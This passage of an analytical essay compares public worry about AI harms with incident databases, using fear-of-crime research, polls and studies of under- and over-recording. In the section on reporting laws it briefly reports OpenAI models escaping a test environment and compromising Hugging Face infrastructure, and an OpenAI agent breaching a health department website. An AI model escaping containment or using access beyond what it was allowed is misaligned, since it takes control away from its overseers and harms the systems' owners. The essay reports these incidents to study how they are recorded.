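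The criminologist Martin Innes developed a similar idea for neighbourhoods. According to Grant (2015), in *Book Review*, his book *Signal Crimes* offers a framework for how crime, disorder and the justice system's reaction affect people's sense of safety. A signal crime is an event that people read as a warning of a wider danger. After one attempted abduction outside a school, for example, parents may drive their children there for years, while a dozen car thefts in the same streets change nobody's habits.

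Inferring a wider risk from a single case can be more reasonable with AI than with crime, where one offender is often weak evidence of danger on the next street. Millions of people may be using the same AI model, so a fault that harms one of them could harm others in the same way. The risk to others depends on whether the harm came from the shared system or from something unusual about the user and how they used it. A newspaper reader usually can't tell which, and sometimes the developer can't either.

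### News, experience and the fear of crime

Crime provides the longest test of whether worry follows the news or people's own lives. US crime fell steeply after the early 1990s, but in most years a majority of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that it had gone up. People in England and Wales also went on believing that national crime was rising while it fell, but they were much less gloomy about their own area. This points to the media, because people know their own streets partly at first hand and the rest of the country almost entirely through other people's reports. However, the British crime survey did not ask about online fraud until 2015, so some people who said crime was rising may have been thinking of crimes that the figures left out.

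The British survey also found that tabloid readers were more likely than broadsheet readers to think national crime had risen a lot. That could be because tabloids print more frightening stories, but people choose their newspapers, and the two groups also differ in income and where they live. A comparison of readers at one point in time can't separate these causes.

Comparing victims with non-victims is no easier, because the young men who suffer the most violence tend to report the least fear. The American political scientist Wesley Skogan avoided this problem in the 1980s by interviewing the same residents of Newark and Houston twice. People who had become victims between the two interviews were more worried at the second, even after accounting for their earlier worry. Geographers have found a similar effect for floods and droughts. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite field surveys in which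 people judged a natural hazard more accurately if it had struck recently and affected their livelihood.

Crime research gives much stronger evidence that people misjudge risk in the country as a whole than in their own lives. For AI, polls about harm to society are therefore the most likely to reflect errors that come from the news.

### What moves worry about AI

The best experimental evidence on messages about AI comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some critics had argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

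Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but as little as possible in style. Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with opening sentences. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

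The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, the same question on a ten-point scale showed a rise of 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Reading about AI catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The main sign that catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce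 it.

So headlines can change beliefs about AI risk, as the misjudgement view requires, but reading five in a row changed those beliefs by about a quarter of a point. The experiments can't show how long the effect lasts or what years of such headlines would do, and they cover only individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that catastrophic narratives could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

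In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. If dread and vividness determined people's judgement, we would expect extinction to rank higher. In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report testing campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. But willingness to join a campaign is not a measure of worry, because a person can be frightened of something and think nothing can be done about it.

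In Hoes and Gilardi's data, people rated the impact of existential outcomes, if they were to happen, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. Taken literally, this would mean they think human extinction is no worse than biased software. More likely, many respondents used the scale only to indicate that an outcome would be bad, which is a reason to be cautious about ratings of this kind.

Studies of people's ordinary news habits give less clear results than the experiments. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American survey in which following AI news could go with both more trust in AI and more fear of it. This is easier to explain if AI news includes both medical breakthroughs and deepfake scandals than if the media simply frighten people. In a 2021 experiment that the review also covers, presenting AI as progress raised support for related policies,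 while presenting it as a risk lowered that support.

The order of survey questions can affect which harms come to mind. In a survey reported in *Data concerns undermine AI applications for climate*, 72% of respondents named the use of personal data without consent as a negative effect of AI. They had just answered questions about privacy, and the researchers think this probably primed them.

There is even less evidence on personal harm. In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about deepfake scams. Most had seen few harmful deepfakes before, thought of the technology as entertainment and underestimated its risks. During the scam they trusted a familiar voice and did not check whether it was real. The availability heuristic predicts that people with no bad examples to recall will underestimate a risk. But a study of people's experiences of being scammed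 will tend to include people who were too trusting and miss those who were suspicious and hung up. A study like Skogan's that interviewed the same people before and after AI harmed some of them would be far more informative.

### Women, older people and the cost of being a victim

In criminologists' best-known example of apparent misjudgement, women and older people often fear crime more than young men do, although they are less likely to become victims, at least of street violence.

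The usual reply is that a victimisation rate measures how often a crime happens, not how badly it harms the victim. Suppose a young man has a 4% chance of being attacked in the street this year and an elderly woman has a 1% chance. He would probably only be bruised, but she might break a hip and never live alone again. If an attack would be ten times as bad for her, her expected harm is two and a half times his.

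Her low rate may also result from her fear. If she goes out after dark once a week and he goes out five times, her 1% comes from 52 evenings and his 4% from 260, so each evening out is slightly more dangerous for her than for him. She also has less control over what happens if someone attacks her, since she can't fight or run.

This is a good reply, but it can be stretched to excuse any fear. If the harm people fear always counts as serious enough to justify the fear, nobody can ever misjudge a risk. Measuring seriousness separately, for example by asking victims, avoids this problem. Voce and colleagues mention that Australian victims of cybercrime ranked online stalking and harassment as the most harmful kind, which makes the high level of worry about location tracking less surprising.

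In the Australian data on AI, men were more likely than women to think six of the 18 misuses were common, and also more likely to expect those six to target them or someone they know. For example, 40.0% of men and 34.7% of women expected this of AI bots that harass people online, and 31.1% of men and 25.1% of women expected it of smart home devices used to terrorise or gaslight someone. These answers don't necessarily reverse the pattern found in criminology, because they are about likelihood and the puzzle there is about fear. A woman can think an AI-generated nude of herself less likely than a man thinks one of himself, and still fear it more.

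The men may also be right, since they may be targeted more often. The Australian Institute of Criminology reports that fraud and scams rose in 2025, particularly among men and people aged 25 to 49. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a survey of 6,109 people in Britain, New Zealand and Australia in which men reported more abuse through deepfakes and digitally altered images than women did. However, that survey dates from 2019, before image generators were widely available, and altered images include crude edits as well as deepfakes.

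Groups with equal numbers of victims can also suffer very unequal harm. One person might find their face pasted onto a cartoon in a group chat, while another learns that a former partner has sent their employer fake pornography of them. Both would answer yes to a broad question about altered images. A ministry that saw only the percentages might decide that men need the most protection, even though the worst cases could be mostly among women. To find out, a survey would need to ask separately how likely people think a harm is, how bad it would be and how much they could do about it.

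People also have less control over AI harm than over street crime. People who fear street crime can stay at home, but avoiding AI does not stop others from cloning their voices or altering their photographs. Voce and colleagues cite research in which people who feared online crime gave up internet banking or shopping but did not take more precautions. They lose the benefits of the technology and may be no safer from someone else's use of it. Older people also have particular reason to fear scams, because retirees who lose their savings have little time to earn them back.

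### The record as a yardstick

Misjudgement convincingly explains some of the mismatch. It fits people who think national crime is rising when it isn't, and people who feel safe with a technology because they use it every day. It may also explain part of the fear of rare AI harms, if people overestimate how often these happen, as the Oregon students did with rare causes of death.

To call a fear mistaken, though, one has to know the true figure. Lichtenstein and colleagues could look up how many Americans died of each cause because the authorities record causes of death, although they suspected that the official figures undercounted suicide. Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI harms. The incident databases consist mostly of cases that reached the news, which is a problem for anyone who blames the news for exaggerated fears. If people's fears and the database entries both came from the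 news, they should look alike. They could still differ somewhat, since a story that runs for weeks frightens many people but adds only one entry to the AI Incident Database.

Experts are no more reliable as a standard. In the Pew survey, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports lower figures on a comparable question, with 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public favourable. How wrong the public appears to be therefore depends a great deal on which specialists it is compared with.

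A database can also make accurate beliefs look wrong. In a hypothetical year, AI voice scams have 10,000 victims and self-driving cars have 20 serious crashes. If one scam in a thousand reaches the database and half of the crashes do, each harm gets ten entries. The two would seem equally common in the database, so someone who correctly believed that the scams were 500 times as common as the crashes would appear badly mistaken.

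## The view that the records miss most of the harm

Perceptions of AI harm may diverge from incident evidence because the records are incomplete. On this view, most AI harm belongs to the "dark figure", the harm that goes unrecorded. Someone whose neighbour has lost money to a voice-cloning scam knows of a harm that may never reach an incident database. If enough people have such knowledge, public worry could be a better guide to AI harm than a database built from news stories.

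The people who keep incident records agree that the records are incomplete. The OECD accepts that the incidents and hazards in its monitor are probably only a subset of those worldwide, and Atherton, who edits entries for the AIID, says its work always captures a fraction of reality. But incompleteness alone wouldn't explain why people and databases rank harms differently. For that, recording rates would have to differ a lot from one harm to another. If one case in a thousand of every harm reached the AIID, the database would be far too small but would still rank the harms correctly.

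### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel that an event passes through on its way to a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives, and get the record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

Slow and scattered harms are the first to go unrecorded, because nobody notices them. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. If the model lowered their chance of a loan from 60% to 55%, no applicant could tell, since the lender would have turned down most of the rejected applicants anyway. Only someone who compared thousands of decisions would see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone does.

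Other victims know they were harmed but don't suspect AI. Americans sent the FBI about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and about 4,400 of these referred to AI. Mengesha and colleagues think AI played a part in more of them, because 85% of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. A victim who fell for an attractive profile picture may not know whether AI generated it. Similarly, someone wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition may never learn that police used it. One entry that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 concerns Kimberlee Williams, whom Maryland police allegedly arrested because of a facial recognition lead in 2021.

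Harm also goes unrecorded when victims don't report it. Shame keeps many people quiet about sexual images and scams, and in older American surveys only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Companies have commercial reasons not to publicise incidents, even those they disclose in surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, includes a survey of business leaders in which 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as a year earlier. Among those organisations, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

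Journalists prefer stories that are dramatic and new. The AIID has two recent entries about scammers who used AI images of a missing dog to demand money from its owners in Florida for a fake vet bill. That makes a good local story, but a routine investment scam that empties someone's pension may not, especially if the paper ran a similar story last month. The share of cases that get recorded could therefore fall as a harm becomes common, and a database could show the harm levelling off while it is still growing.

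Finally, somebody has to submit the story and an editor has to accept it. Stanford HAI notes that the AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose that 90% of the victims of a voice-cloning scam realise what has happened, 30% of those suspect AI, 10% of those tell anyone outside the family, 5% of those cases get into the news and the database picks up half of the stories:

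0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0007

About seven cases in 10,000 would reach the database, although no single step looks unreasonable. A robotaxi that hits a cyclist in San Francisco is much more likely to be recorded, because the car visibly has no driver, there are witnesses, and the operator has to report the crash to a regulator.

These percentages are invented, but official files show that the records do miss a large share of incidents. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues count 1,021 such reports for 2025. The AIID recorded 362 incidents of all kinds worldwide that year. Most of the crashes only damaged property, so many would never have made the news, and two companies can report the same crash. For deepfake investment scams on Americans, Mengesha and colleagues found 21 matching AIID entries in 2025, compared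 with the 4,400 complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. The gap is very large even though some entries cover many victims.

### A search of Kosovo's press

The incidents in the AIID also depend on where its editors look. In spring 2026, reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to read the local coverage more closely and then work back through earlier coverage. He wanted to know what the record would look like if he collected incidents that media outside the country had mostly ignored.

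Fifteen of the 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. They include fake videos of politicians in compromising scenes, invented interviews with voters, and airport videos that seemed to show emigrants flying home to support or oppose the politician Albin Kurti. Fourteen of the fifteen belong to the group on political influence, which has 25 entries and is the second largest of Atherton's ten groups. Without the Kosovo entries, it would have 11 and tie for sixth. A ranking of AI harms based on that quarter's entries would have put political manipulation near the top largely because an editor had become curious about Kosovo.

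As Atherton says, the search preserves cases that would otherwise be hard to find from abroad. It also gives a rough idea of how much is missing. If an equally careful search found fifteen cases in each of the world's 190 or so countries, the AIID would gain nearly 3,000 entries, more than it has collected in its history. Kosovo is probably not typical, because its politics were unusually heated and elections encourage fake campaign videos. Still, the cases were already in published news reports. A search like this recovers harms that the press reported but the database missed, so it leaves out victims who never told a journalist.

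### Why rising counts are hard to read

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that the AIID's yearly total rose from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024, and Stanford HAI gives 362 for 2025, which is growth of about 55% a year. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over half a year.

Part of this growth could come from how the databases work. More than a third of the AIID's entries from May to July 2026 concern events from before 2026, so the totals for past years keep changing. The OECD switched to its current method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older entries since then. If the new method catches more cases than the old one, the OECD's monitor will show a jump even if the number of incidents did not rise.

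The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which makes the rise in their number look less alarming. But that share doesn't measure how safe AI is, because it would also fall if the press published more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

The count also depends on exposure and the recording rate. Rearranging that relation gives

harm per unit of exposure = recorded incidents ÷ (exposure × recording rate)

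The AIID's total was 1.55 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. Suppose that exposure grew by a factor of 1.5 and that the recording rate rose by a factor of 1.2 because more reporters were covering AI. Harm per unit of exposure would then have changed by a factor of 1.55 ÷ (1.5 × 1.2), or 0.86, a fall of about 14%. Total harm would still have risen by about 29%, because the growth in exposure outweighed the fall in harm per unit.

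The conclusion depends heavily on the recording rate, which nobody knows. This table keeps the 55% rise in incidents and the 50% rise in exposure, and changes only the assumption about recording:

| Recording rate | Harm per unit of exposure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | Down 14% | Up 29% |
| Unchanged | Up 3% | Up 55% |
| Down 20% | Up 29% | Up 94% |

If journalists have tired of stories about deepfake scams, the share of incidents that gets recorded is quite possibly falling. The same database total is therefore consistent with AI becoming either safer to use or much more dangerous.

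Mengesha and colleagues try to get around this by asking narrower questions. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what counts as a harmful event, and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm for two periods, using official data if possible and otherwise combining partial sources or asking experts. The harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling. If exposure is falling, the harm is "concentrating" when harm per unit is rising and "receding" when it isn't. If the evidence is too weak, the analyst calls the trend unclassifiable.

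Comparing two periods cancels out a constant error. If a source records one case in fifty in both years, the trend will be right even though both totals are fifty times too low. But if the source starts recording one in thirty, the trend will be wrong.

Self-driving cars are the best case for measuring a rate of harm, because crash reports are compulsory. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. On that estimate, crashes per million miles would have fallen from 9.4 to 5.4. One newspaper could truthfully report that crashes had almost doubled, and another that the cars had become much safer. The crash figures are more reliable than the mileage, which Mengesha and colleagues partly extrapolated from milestones announced by one company, Waymo.

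Deepfake investment scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on big financial firms are among the AI harms that worry people most. Neither could be classified because there is no good figure for exposure, since criminals don't disclose how many people they try to cheat.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a statistical model that also corrects for reporting delays and public attention. The model uses Google searches as a sign of attention, to separate a real rise in harm from a burst of interest. But people also search more when more harm occurs, so the correction could remove part of a real increase. For deepfakes, the model estimates exposure partly from how many users have marked open-source deepfake projects as favourites on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That number gives some indication of the supply of tools, but little indication of how many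 people have been targeted with them.

### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to American users who turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

They used a language model to search the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both of the 2024 entries concerned one person's suicide. The model estimated that the twelve entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, which would mean at least a 5,000-fold rise in a year.

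The apparent explosion of harm reflected OpenAI's decision to publish a number, not a real surge. Six of the twelve entries were about individuals, three were about safety tests in which researchers had drawn out harmful replies, and three were about wider patterns. Two of these last three produced almost the whole total. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

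Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They started with the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have such conversations, and they applied that rate to all chatbots.

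OpenAI had also published how often its models responded badly in tests. From these results, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Under these assumptions, there were about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad conversations fell from 60% to 33%, but their number rose by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as mitigating, though not confidently. They calculated a weight of 59% for that label, 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

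The 60% figure is probably too high. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it described as "challenging", and a chatbot that fails most of the hard cases may handle ordinary ones well. The estimate also treats every other company's chatbot like ChatGPT. The direction of the trend is more believable than the estimate of millions, because exaggerating every figure by the same factor would not change the direction.

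The study supports the view that the records miss a great deal. Even if its estimate were a hundred times too high, that would leave 40,000 bad conversations, far more than the handful of entries. But most people who get a poor reply presumably come to no physical harm from it, so the records would be missing fewer than 40,000 injuries, and fewer suicides still. The AIID mostly records conversations that ended in tragedy, and it could include a much higher share of those than of bad conversations overall.

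### Islington, and the crimes nobody had asked about

British criminologists had a similar argument in the 1980s. The first national crime survey had found that an average household could expect a burglary once in 40 years, which made many people's fears look excessive. A group who called themselves left realists, including Jock Young and John Lea, objected that few people live in an average place, and that poor people in inner cities suffered much more crime than the average suggested. They argued that criminologists on the left who dismissed fear of crime as a panic stirred up by newspapers were ignoring working-class people's experience.

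Trevor Jones, Brian MacLean and Young tested this in Islington, a London borough with a lot of poverty. Their Islington Crime Survey, published in 1986, covered about 2,000 households and asked detailed questions about violence against women, much of which never reached the police. About a third of households had suffered a serious crime such as burglary, robbery or sexual assault in the previous year, so residents' high anxiety about crime reflected a real risk.

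The researchers chose a borough where crime was high, so Islington doesn't prove that fear is generally accurate. But it shows that reasonable people can look foolish when their fears are judged against an average. A national figure for sexual deepfakes, for instance, could be tiny while girls at one school have good reason to be afraid. The left realists said that the official figures were incomplete, and they also did their own count.

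Victimisation surveys also miss some crimes. For decades the survey for England and Wales asked about burglary, theft and violence but left out most fraud and computer crime. After the Office for National Statistics added questions on both, its estimate for the year to September 2016 was 11.8 million crimes, including 3.6 million frauds and 2 million computer offences. The added questions almost doubled the estimate, which would otherwise have been 6.2 million.

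The new figures make the people who said crime was rising look less ignorant, but they don't prove that it was, because nobody measured fraud in the same way in the 1990s. AI harm also lacks comparable earlier measurements, so the first good survey could reveal an enormous amount of harm without showing whether it had increased since the previous year.

### What companies have to report

Governments could improve the records by making companies report incidents, as US rules do for self-driving cars. So far, reporting laws mostly cover events other than those common in the databases.

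The EU AI Act has the widest scope. It requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit, to report serious incidents to national authorities once the rules for those systems apply to them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report incidents to the European AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports.

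An early case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the European AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

American rules are narrower. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names California, New York and Illinois as the states that have passed laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that Illinois's law starts in 2027.

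New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets high thresholds, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". These incidents include loss of control over a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), if either causes death or bodily injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

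Almost nothing in the AIID comes close to that threshold. A woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast. If the same scam happened in Buffalo in 2027, nobody would have to report it to the state. A loss of control that only damages computers, as at Hugging Face, would not qualify under the clause that requires death or injury.

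The public won't see the reports either, because the RAISE Act exempts them from New York's public records law and California's law doesn't require disclosure. A narrow law can still be sensible if its purpose is to warn officials of disasters, but it will do little to reduce the number of unrecorded scams, deepfakes and unfair decisions.

Australia may go further. According to an OECD entry from November 2026, the government will set up an AI regulator with powers to demand rapid incident reports. The plan follows an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website in June. It will add more to the record if the reporting duty covers ordinary harms and not only security breaches.

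### Databases can also count too much

But the databases also contain events that shouldn't count. The AIID accepts unproven allegations, and the OECD's monitor can turn a single case into several entries. The entry on Australia's planned regulator is classed as an incident, although it covers a government announcement about something that had happened five months earlier.

Some entries are also trivial. In November 2026 the OECD listed an incident in which Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted the lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who got them back. On the same day it listed as a hazard the Norwegian government's decision to restrict new data centres because of their electricity use.

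Overcounting can be severe. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for their study of self-harm, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained, with four victims in total.

Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless think that even a database that overcounts some incidents gives a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is plausible for scams, where official complaints alone outnumber the entries by hundreds to one. It is less plausible for rare events that attract heavy coverage. Nearly every death caused by a factory robot may reach the news, and five follow-up articles could turn one death into five entries. Overcounting and undercounting don't cancel out, because they affect different harms. Together they make the database exaggerate rare, famous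 events even more relative to common, private ones.

The gaps in the records are a good reason not to use the databases to rank harms, but they don't show that the public ranks them correctly. Harms can go unrecorded whether or not people fear them. A credit-scoring model that nobody notices is missing from people's worries as well as from the AI Incident Database. Better records might even widen the mismatch between perception and evidence if most of the hidden harm is of kinds that few people think about.

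The dark figure is also too convenient an argument, because someone could use it to defend any fear. For example, 45.5% of Australians expected AI location tracking to affect them or someone they know. People who are tracked secretly often don't find out, so the records surely miss many cases, but that would be true whether the real share were 45% or 4%.

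## The view that worry about AI is about more than personal danger

Even a complete record of AI harm might not match what people tell pollsters, because many of them may not be talking about harm to themselves. Someone who says AI worries them could be thinking of their children's prospects, the companies that build it, or how fast the world seems to be changing. If so, the public may be judging risk quite well and the databases may be recording incidents accurately, but poll results would still differ from the databases because they measure different things.

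### Episodes of fear and general unease

In *Experience and expression* (2004), the criminologist Jonathan Jackson linked people's sense of the risk of crime to their views of their neighbourhood, including its cohesion and disorder, and to their wider social values. A resident who sees teenagers drinking at a bus stop every evening may say she is worried about robbery to express a judgement about the place, that nobody seems to be in charge of the street any more. Both she and a man who crossed the road in fear after hearing footsteps behind him might tell an interviewer that they are "fairly worried".

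The standard survey question can't distinguish between these two people because it covers how worried they are but not when they last worried. In *The frequency of the fear of crime* (2004), Farrall and Gadd asked people how often and how strongly they felt fearful, and found that few feared crime frequently. Interviewers for the British Crime Survey tried the same approach in 2003–04, asking whether people had worried about a crime in the past year, how many times, and how worried they had felt on the last occasion.

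*Reassessing the fear of crime* (2008) compares answers to the new questions with answers to the old ones. Few people often had specific episodes of worry, and the old questions made fear look like a bigger part of daily life than it was. Someone can honestly say they are worried about burglary without remembering any evening when they felt worried.

Jackson, Emily Gray and Stephen Farrall report in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Untangling the fear of crime* that episodes of worry were typical of people who lived in high-crime areas and had been victims or knew victims. People in safer areas more often had a diffuse anxiety that was partly about other social changes and the economy. Trust was central to their explanation. People became concerned about crime when they thought that those around them no longer shared their norms, and when they lost confidence in each other and in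 local institutions. The three developed this into a full model in *Social order and the fear of crime in contemporary times* (2009).

Infrequent worry can be sincere and justified. Most drivers know that motorways can be dangerous but rarely feel afraid on one. People also forget brief moments of worry, so questions about the past year probably undercount them.

### Useful and damaging worry

Worry can also do people good. Jackson and Gray (2010), in *Functional fear and public insecurities about crime*, found that a quarter of worried Londoners took precautions that made them feel safer, and that neither the worry nor the precautions reduced their quality of life. They called this functional worry, and called worry that makes life worse dysfunctional. *Feelings and functions in the fear of crime* (2011) combines this distinction with how often people worry, in a survey of seven London neighbourhoods.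 Its scale runs from the unworried, through people whose mild worry prompts them to act, to people whose frequent worry damages their lives.

The same distinction applies to AI. Two sisters who read about voice cloning might agree on a password for emergency phone calls and then give it no more thought. Their worry has done them almost no harm. A grandfather who stops answering unknown numbers, and so misses a call from the hospital, is worse off. A government that tried to reassure all three could take away the sisters' reason to be careful.

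One weakness of the definition is that it depends on whether people feel safer. The sisters would count as functional worriers even if their password were easy to guess, such as the name of a dog that often appears in their social media posts.

It is even harder to tell which worries about jobs are useful. In King's College London's survey of April 2026, 30% of British university students said they would choose a different subject given the growth of AI, and 12% said they would not go to university at all. Students have to make these choices years before anyone knows whether AI will take over the work they were training for. Changing course is a sensible precaution if it does, but a serious mistake if it doesn't.

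### Worry about other people

If much of the worry about AI is a judgement about society, we would expect people to worry more about society than about themselves. They do, both in polls on jobs and in other polls. King's College London found that 60% of the British public thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, while only 27% thought it had harmed their own.

But worry about other people isn't always symbolic. Konduparty reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026 in which 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. In the Quinnipiac poll three months earlier, 30% of employed Americans were concerned about their own job. The polls differ in wording and respondents, so the 23-point difference is only suggestive. Still, a retired couple may depend on a daughter's wages, and a survey that asks only about "you" and "society" will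 group their practical worry with a general dislike of change.

### Control, accountability and trust

When pollsters ask for details, many of the answers are about who is in charge. Quinnipiac University found that 80% of Americans would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor. When asked to suppose that AI had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both an AI and a human to read their scan, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only the AI. Some of the 81% may have reasoned that two readers catch more mistakes than one, but the 14% chose the reader described as less accurate.

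In *BSA 42*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked the British public about eight uses of AI. The most common concerns were over-reliance and inaccuracy. For example, 57% thought the police might rely too heavily on facial recognition.

Distrust of the people behind AI is just as widespread. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* (2026) adds that only 5% believed the organisations leading AI development represented their interests. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that in a survey by Anthropic, itself an AI developer, 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about AI. In Britain, 65% expected the economic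 benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, according to King's College London.

An incident database could hold some of this in principle, but only the parts that happen as events:

| Concern | What a database could count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on AI | A wrongful arrest after officers trusted a facial recognition match | Officers' slow loss of their own judgement |
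| Nobody accountable | A benefits claimant who gets no explanation and no appeal | The fear that nobody would answer for a future mistake |
| Lost human contact | Very little, perhaps a care home that replaces its night staff with robots | Loneliness that builds up over years |
| Distrust of companies | A firm that hides a safety failure | The belief that firms don't act in the public's interest |
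| Unequal benefits | Nothing, because there is no single event | The share of income that goes to investors |

Researchers can measure most of the items in the right-hand column in other ways. Economists already track how income is split between workers and owners, and researchers can use surveys to ask people about loneliness.

### Does worry follow trust and values?

If worry about AI mainly expresses concerns wider than personal danger, it should depend more on people's trust and values than on their contact with AI or the harm it has done them. The evidence partly supports this.

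*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* reports a regression using a May 2024 survey of about 1,200 Americans, which measured their average concern about eight possible results of AI on a seven-point scale. People with the most trust in science were about one point less concerned than those with the least, after accounting for AI use, gender, party and other characteristics. People who agreed most strongly that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI were 1.3 points more concerned than those who agreed least. Trust in science is the fairer test, because the other statement is itself about AI and worried people would be likely to agree with it.

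People who used AI tools such as ChatGPT were also less concerned. The coefficient was −0.26, but *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* describes use as a five-step scale in one place and seems to treat it as yes or no in another. The difference between heavy users and non-users could therefore be a quarter of a point or a whole point, a gap large enough to affect how use compares with values. Party affiliation made no difference to concern.

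The Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports a survey of more than 1,500 American workers. Of the variation in their fears about jobs that its model could explain, beliefs accounted for 45 to 47%, AI use for 37 to 38%, and characteristics such as income and age for the remaining 16 to 17%. Workers who thought that America no longer values hard work, or that good jobs are hard to find, were more likely to see AI as a threat. The belief about hard work reflects general unease, but workers may have learned that good jobs are hard to find from a long, unsuccessful job search. Counting that as a "belief" makes the expressive view look stronger than it is.

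The largest of the studies, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), covers 40,960 people in 24 countries. The best predictor of whether someone thought AI was good or bad for humanity was whether they thought science and technology make the world better, and this was among the leading predictors in every country. Given one person who thought AI good and one who thought it bad, the full model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 75% without the question on science.

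They also sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position. The share who thought AI good ranged from 49% among one group of religious traditionalists to 62% among one group of secular individualists. But differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation between individuals, so a person's broad outlook on life is a very weak predictor of their view of AI. Judging AI bad for humanity also differs from worrying about it.

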